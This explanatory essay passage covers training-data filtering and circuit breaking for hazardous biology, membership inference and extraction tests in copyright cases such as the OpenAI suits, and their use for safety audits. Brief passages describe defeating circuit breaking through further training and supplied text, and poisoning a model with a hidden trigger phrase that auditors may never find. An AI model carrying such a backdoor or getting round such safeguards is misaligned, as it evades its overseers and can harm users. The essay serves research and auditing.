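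They also compared filtering with circuit breaking, which alters a trained model so that it processes hazardous text in a scrambled way. The two worked about equally well at first. After further training on Wikipedia articles, the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not improve, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working.

When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it as well as the unfiltered one did. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied text. Filtered models' ability to use supplied text can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private, because the company could give trusted researchers access to a database of sensitive biology and withhold it from everyone else.

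The evidence for filtering is better than the evidence for removal afterwards, but it comes from small models. Bogen and colleagues warn that a much more capable model might work out some of the missing biology from the chemistry and genetics that remain, and an experiment on a model with 6.9 billion weights can't rule that out. Filtering by subject also removes harmless documents that use the same vocabulary. Filtering out one novel is more precise, but the developer also has to catch pirated copies and long quotations.

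Filtering also comes too late for the models already at issue in lawsuits. To filter a book out of GPT-4's training data, OpenAI would have to train a replacement model, which would cost about as much as replacing GPT-4 if a judge ordered it destroyed.

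## Whether extraction tests can show what a model was trained on

A developer that filters a novel or a set of virology papers out of its training data may have to convince a court or a regulator that it did so. An author who suspects that a company trained on her book has to prove it. If neither can show the training data, both may turn to tests of the model. These tests can sometimes prove that a model was trained on a text, but they can hardly ever prove that it wasn't.

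### Why a match proves more than a miss

Suppose a judge thinks there is a 50% chance that a company trained its model on a certain novel. An expert's test can extract a long passage from the model for 2% of the books it was trained on and for 1 in 10,000 of all other books (these figures are invented). If the test succeeds, the probability that the company used the novel rises to 99.5%. If it fails, the probability falls only to 49.5%, because the test also fails for 98% of the books the model was trained on.

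The *New York Times* litigation shows the same thing on a large scale. OpenAI reports that experts for the *Times*, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis sent its models more than 250 million prompts meant to make them copy articles. The experts recovered parts of fewer than 2.6% of those publishers' articles, and on average under 4.4% of the text of each of these. According to PPC Land, the publishers' experts believe OpenAI trained on 6.3 million of the 10.8 million articles in the suits, or 58%. If they are right, the prompts recovered nothing from most of the articles in the training data.

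A long match is much more informative than a short one, because luck can't explain it. But it doesn't show which file the model learned from. A famous paragraph of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* could come from a licensed e-book, a pirate library or a student's essay. If a model reproduces a whole novel, quotations can't be the source, but the copy could be legal or pirated, since both contain the same words. Quirks of an edition, like the line about Hagrid's motorbike in the *Harry Potter* text that Llama reproduced, can narrow the search, but they don't show who supplied the file. The judge in *Bartz* treated training on books differently from downloading pirated copies, so the source can decide a case.

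A model's knowledge of a book's content is even weaker evidence that it was trained on the book. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) notes that some authors cited ChatGPT's ability to summarize their books as a sign that OpenAI had trained on them. A model trained only on Wikipedia and reviews could write such a summary.

### Membership inference, step by step

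Models never reproduce most of their training data, so researchers also look for subtler signs that a model was trained on a text. Membership inference tests whether the text is slightly more predictable to the model than it would be without that training. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) set out the basic method for models that sort records into categories. They were concerned about privacy, because learning that someone's record is in a hospital dataset can reveal that the person was a patient.

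For a language model, a common version works as follows:

1. Calculate the model's loss on the text, which measures how badly the model predicts it. If the text has *n* tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability pᵢ, then loss = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ). A lower loss means a better prediction.
2. Calculate the loss of a reference model that did not train on the text, and subtract the first loss from the second. The difference is the score.
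3. Score a set of texts that the first model did not train on, and choose a threshold that few of them exceed.
4. Classify any text above the threshold as a member of the training data.

Suppose the model's loss on a chapter is 2.10, the reference model's is 2.30, and only 1% of the texts in step 3 score above 0.15 (invented figures). The chapter scores 0.20, so the test classifies it as a member. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains step 2 by noting that a text both models predict well is simply easy. Some tests use less computation by skipping the reference model and using the loss alone.

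The true positive rate is the share of members that the test correctly flags. The false positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags, here 1%. At that rate, if someone tests 10,000 books that the developer never used, the test will flag about 100 of them.

Researchers often summarize a test by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

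### Why early successes misled

To evaluate a test, researchers need texts that they know were in or out of the training data, and many used dates to sort them. In the WikiMIA benchmark, Wikipedia material from before 2017 counted as members and material from after 2023 as non-members. Several tests reached an AUC of about 0.8 on data collected this way.

But an article that mentions a referendum in February 2023 can be dated from its text. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that simple programs beat the published tests on several of these benchmarks without consulting the model. The tests could have scored well just by telling old articles from new ones.

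In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built a fairer benchmark from the public training data of OLMo 2. They matched members and non-members on vocabulary and, where they could, on date and quality. A program that read only the texts then did no better than chance at telling the groups apart. The best of 18 membership tests reached an average AUC of only 0.68. One of the simplest tests, which compares a text's loss with how far a standard compression program can shrink it, was among those that reached this score. Results improved as the models grew from 1 billion to 13 billion weights but levelled off at 32 billion. When the team deliberately mismatched the two groups, AUCs shifted by up to 0.42, far more than the best test's margin of 0.18 over chance.

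Tests can also give false positives on records that closely resemble a training record. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that this happens frequently. They imagine an auditor presenting a positive result to a jury, and the accused company replying that the same test also flags similar records it never used.

### The missing comparison

Zhang and colleagues argue that membership inference can't prove that a commercial model trained on a particular text. To know the false positive rate, an expert would need to know how the same model would score that text if the developer had left it out. Nobody outside OpenAI can retrain GPT-4 without one novel, so experts look for substitutes, and each has a flaw:

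- **Later texts.** Articles published after the model's training can't be members, but they differ in date and often in topic.
- **Texts from either side of the cutoff.** Articles from the weeks just before and after the end of training are much more alike. But the developer may have collected that website a year earlier, in which case neither group is in the data.
- **Unpublished drafts.** An author can compare the published text with a draft that nobody else has seen. The final version is usually more polished, though, and publication changes the rest of the internet.

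Zhang and colleagues illustrate the last problem by imagining that J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model that never trained on the novels would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", because reviews, fan sites and news stories use the name "Harry Potter". The test would wrongly indicate that the model had trained on the books.

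The argument is convincing for commercial models. Extraction tests that use newer books as negative controls are open to some of the same objections, but these objections matter less there because the differences are so large. By contrast, Banaei and colleagues found that training once on a new document raises the model's probability for each token by only about 2% on average, for example from 0.100 to 0.102. A small difference in topic or style can easily hide or imitate that increase. In the same experiment, arXiv papers that were not in the training data became about 4% more predictable per token, apparently because the model had trained on related papers.

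### Stronger tests on larger models

Zhang and colleagues' argument does not establish how well a test would work if researchers had the right comparison. Two teams have since trained the models needed to measure this.

For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models, the largest with about 1 billion weights. Each model trained on a random half of a dataset, so the team could compare models that had seen a given text with models that hadn't. Under typical training conditions, the AUC for detecting whether a text was in the training data stayed below 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. With repeated training on the same data, one AUC rose from 0.57 after one pass to 0.80 after ten.

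The team also found that of the 1,000 texts that scored highest for one of these models, 713 were members and 287 were not. A random pick would have given about 500 of each. None of the 713 was practical to extract, since even the easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Membership inference can therefore detect texts that an extraction test misses, but more than a quarter of its most confident answers in this experiment were wrong.

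Banaei and colleagues came closer to the ideal comparison. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's main training with a few changes to the data. To make these changes, they paired 7,814 documents with others of similar type, length and difficulty, then randomly chose one document from each pair to include. Their reference was the original model, which was trained on the same data in the same order apart from those changes and is as good a reference as any outsider could have.

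For documents that the model saw once, the AUC was 0.767, but at a 1% false positive rate the test identified only 3.8% of members. Suppose a company trained on 1,000 of 11,000 books and the test performed equally well on books. It would flag 38 of the 1,000 and 100 of the other 10,000, so 72% of the flagged books would not have been used in training. With a refined score and a separate threshold for each kind of text, the team identified 31.4% of members, but it added those analyses after planning the study. Repetition again made a large difference, and the test identified most arXiv papers once the model had seen them somewhere between four and eight times.

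Groups of documents are much easier to detect than single ones, because the random variation between documents averages out. With 13 matched pairs, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, at a 5% false positive rate. They needed 14 pairs when they replaced the ideal reference with a model that had trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 when they replaced it with an earlier published version of the model.

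A newspaper could in principle use this method, since it has millions of articles. But none of them were randomly kept out of the training data, and OpenAI doesn't publish earlier versions of GPT-4 to serve as a reference. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) also finds collections easier to detect than individual documents, and it too requires a suitable group of non-members. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) gives a way to limit the share of flagged texts that weren't in the training data. Its guarantee holds only if the known non-members are statistically similar to the non-members under test, which an outsider can't check.

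A developer could also rewrite its data before training. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, fine-tuned models on paraphrased texts and then tested them with the originals. The membership tests became much less accurate, although the models had learned the content. Extraction would presumably fail too, because the model was not trained on the original wording. But the developer must obtain a copy of a book before paraphrasing it, and that may leave a record.

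### Markers planted in advance

Authors can solve the comparison problem if they act before a developer collects their work. Suppose a newspaper adds a random nine-digit number to each article. There are a billion possible numbers, and before publication each is equally likely. After a model comes out, an expert ranks all of them by the model's loss. If the real number is among the best *k* of *N* possibilities,

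false positive rate ≤ k / N.

If the real number ranked in the top 1,000, that would be strong evidence that the model was trained on it, because a rank that high would occur by chance only one time in a million. Zhang and colleagues point out that this calculation doesn't require guessing how a different model would have behaved. The number should be meaningless and preferably hidden from readers, so that other websites don't repeat it.

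Authors can also watermark their prose by slightly favouring certain words chosen with a secret key. Zhang and colleagues report that researchers can detect training on such text when as little as 5% of the data carries the watermark, but that is far more than any one publisher is likely to contribute to a commercial model. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports that its marker was detected 73.4% of the time at a 1% false positive rate, in a model with 7 billion weights and at an injection rate of 10%. It calls the ratio of those two rates, about 73 to 1, strong evidence for a court. But a judge who initially saw a 1 in 100 chance that the company used the text should raise that only to about 43% after a positive result.

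Markers can't help with books that companies have already collected, and data cleaning may remove the markers. PayAuthors' *News publishers' summary-judgment brief alleges Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy* (2026) reports the publishers' claim that OpenAI's software stripped copyright notices from over 99% of their articles. OpenAI says such losses are a side effect of extracting readable text from web pages. Either way, a number hidden in a page's code might well disappear too.

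### Searching the training data

When a developer publishes its training data, an investigator can search it directly. Infini-gram, a search tool that Shi and colleagues used, indexes a whole training set and finds word sequences of any length. Someone who gets a suspicious paragraph from OLMo 2 can search the data for its wording and read any documents that contain it.

Such a search can also correct false assumptions about what a model wasn't trained on. Banaei and colleagues searched 8.3 tebibytes of OLMo 2's training data for overlaps of at least 40 words with documents they had expected to be new. They found 156 documents with such overlaps and replaced them. An expert testing a closed model couldn't have run that check.

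A search for exact wording can miss paraphrases and translations. If it finds the same passage in 200 files, it can't show which of them influenced the model most. The main limitation is that few developers publish their training data. For closed models, only the company or a court-appointed expert can run the search, and the news publishers accuse OpenAI of misrepresenting its ability to search its data.

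### How the OpenAI plaintiffs argue training use

The authors suing OpenAI have access to its records through discovery and rely mainly on them for their case about training. Class Plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) covers 194 books. It describes how OpenAI employees downloaded books from the pirate site Library Genesis, or LibGen, beginning in October 2018. OpenAI called the collections "Libgen1" and "Libgen2" internally, and "Books1" and "Books2" in its paper on GPT-3.

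The authors say that OpenAI deleted the files in the summer of 2022 because of legal concerns, and that these are the only two training datasets it has deleted. They also cite records created during the deletion, but most of their contents are hidden in the public version. The section on outputs is only a few lines long.

The two sides agree on some of what the models were trained on. In its brief on the books, OpenAI says that it used book collections from LibGen to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but that it used nothing from LibGen to train the other models in the case. No extraction test could establish the second claim. If GPT-4 recited a novel, OpenAI could answer that the text came from somewhere else. The claim also doesn't rule out that GPT-4 trained on the authors' books, since the authors say OpenAI got books from other sources too.

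The news publishers rely on similar evidence. OpenAI acknowledges that it used a filtered version of Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages, and that some of those pages contained news articles. PPC Land reports that OpenAI also obtained a research collection of more than 1.8 million *Times* articles from 1987 to 2007, licensed only for non-commercial work on language. According to PayAuthors, the publishers allege that Microsoft gave OpenAI a copy of the index behind its Bing search engine. They also cite an OpenAI researcher's message about "a hack to get around nytimes paywall". The judge has not ruled on these allegations.

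Internal messages can't show which of 10.8 million articles OpenAI copied, so the publishers also compare their articles with the defendants' files. Ziff Davis, for example, counts an article as copied if the defendants' version contains at least 95% of its words, and has a looser rule for revised articles. Comparing two texts is much simpler than testing a model. OpenAI says there is no evidence that it copied the remaining 4.5 million articles.

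Ertan and colleagues note that the earlier *Bartz* ruling on training rested entirely on documents and Anthropic's admissions, with no technical analysis of Claude's behaviour. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws the lesson that companies must be able to prove how they obtained and used their data, and that courts will examine what they delete.

Records have weaknesses too. A download doesn't prove that a book survived filtering and reached the model, and it may be hard to tell from a dataset's name what it contains. The company also controls the records until a court intervenes. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) reports that Meta said it had "intentionally withheld" Llama 2's data mixes for competitive reasons. When records are missing or incomplete, a long extracted passage may be the best evidence an author has.

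### What transfers to safety

Safety researchers and regulators ask similar questions about training data.

| Question | What a test of the model can support | What needs records |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model train on a benchmark's questions? | That it did, if it recites them or does much better on them than on similar unpublished ones | That it saw none of them |
| Did someone poison the data? | That a known trigger makes the model misbehave | Which documents caused this and where they came from |
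| Is a developer's disclosure accurate? | That a specific denial is false | That the disclosure is complete |

Contamination means that a model trained on the questions later used to test it, which can make its score misleadingly high. Detecting contamination is the most promising use for membership inference, because benchmark authors can create the comparison that novelists lack. They can write 1,000 questions, publish a random 500 and keep the rest secret. If a later model does much better on the published half, it has probably trained on those questions or close copies of them. Popular benchmarks also tend to be copied across many websites, and repetition makes them easier to detect. Shi and colleagues found that curated maths problems, including some from the benchmark GSM8K, were considerably easier to detect than other data. Finding no sign of contamination doesn't prove that the data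 was clean, since a developer might have trained on paraphrased questions.

Poisoning is harder to detect from outside. An attacker plants documents that train a model to misbehave, perhaps only when a prompt contains a certain phrase. An auditor who already has the documents can test for them as a group, but one who doesn't know the phrase doesn't know which prompt to try. A model that behaves well on a million other prompts may still be poisoned. Even a positive membership test might not distinguish a poisoned page from a harmless near-copy, for the reason Rezaei and Liu gave. With a searchable copy of the data, the auditor can find every document that contains a suspicious phrase, then use provenance records to see which website the documents came from and which other models were trained on them.

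Disclosure laws give outsiders a statement about training data to check. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The official template covers the main datasets and the most heavily used websites but does not require a list of individual works. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires a high-level summary of the training data, including whether it contains copyrighted or personal information.

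If a developer stated in its training data summary that the data contained no copyrighted books, and its model then reproduced three chapters of a recent novel in an extraction test, the test would show that the statement was false. But if the summary listed only "publicly available web pages", the same output would not contradict it, because a web crawl can pick up a pirated copy. A test also could not show that the developer had omitted a licensed dataset unless the model reproduced something found only in that dataset. To check for omissions, a regulator would have to compare the summary with the developer's own records.
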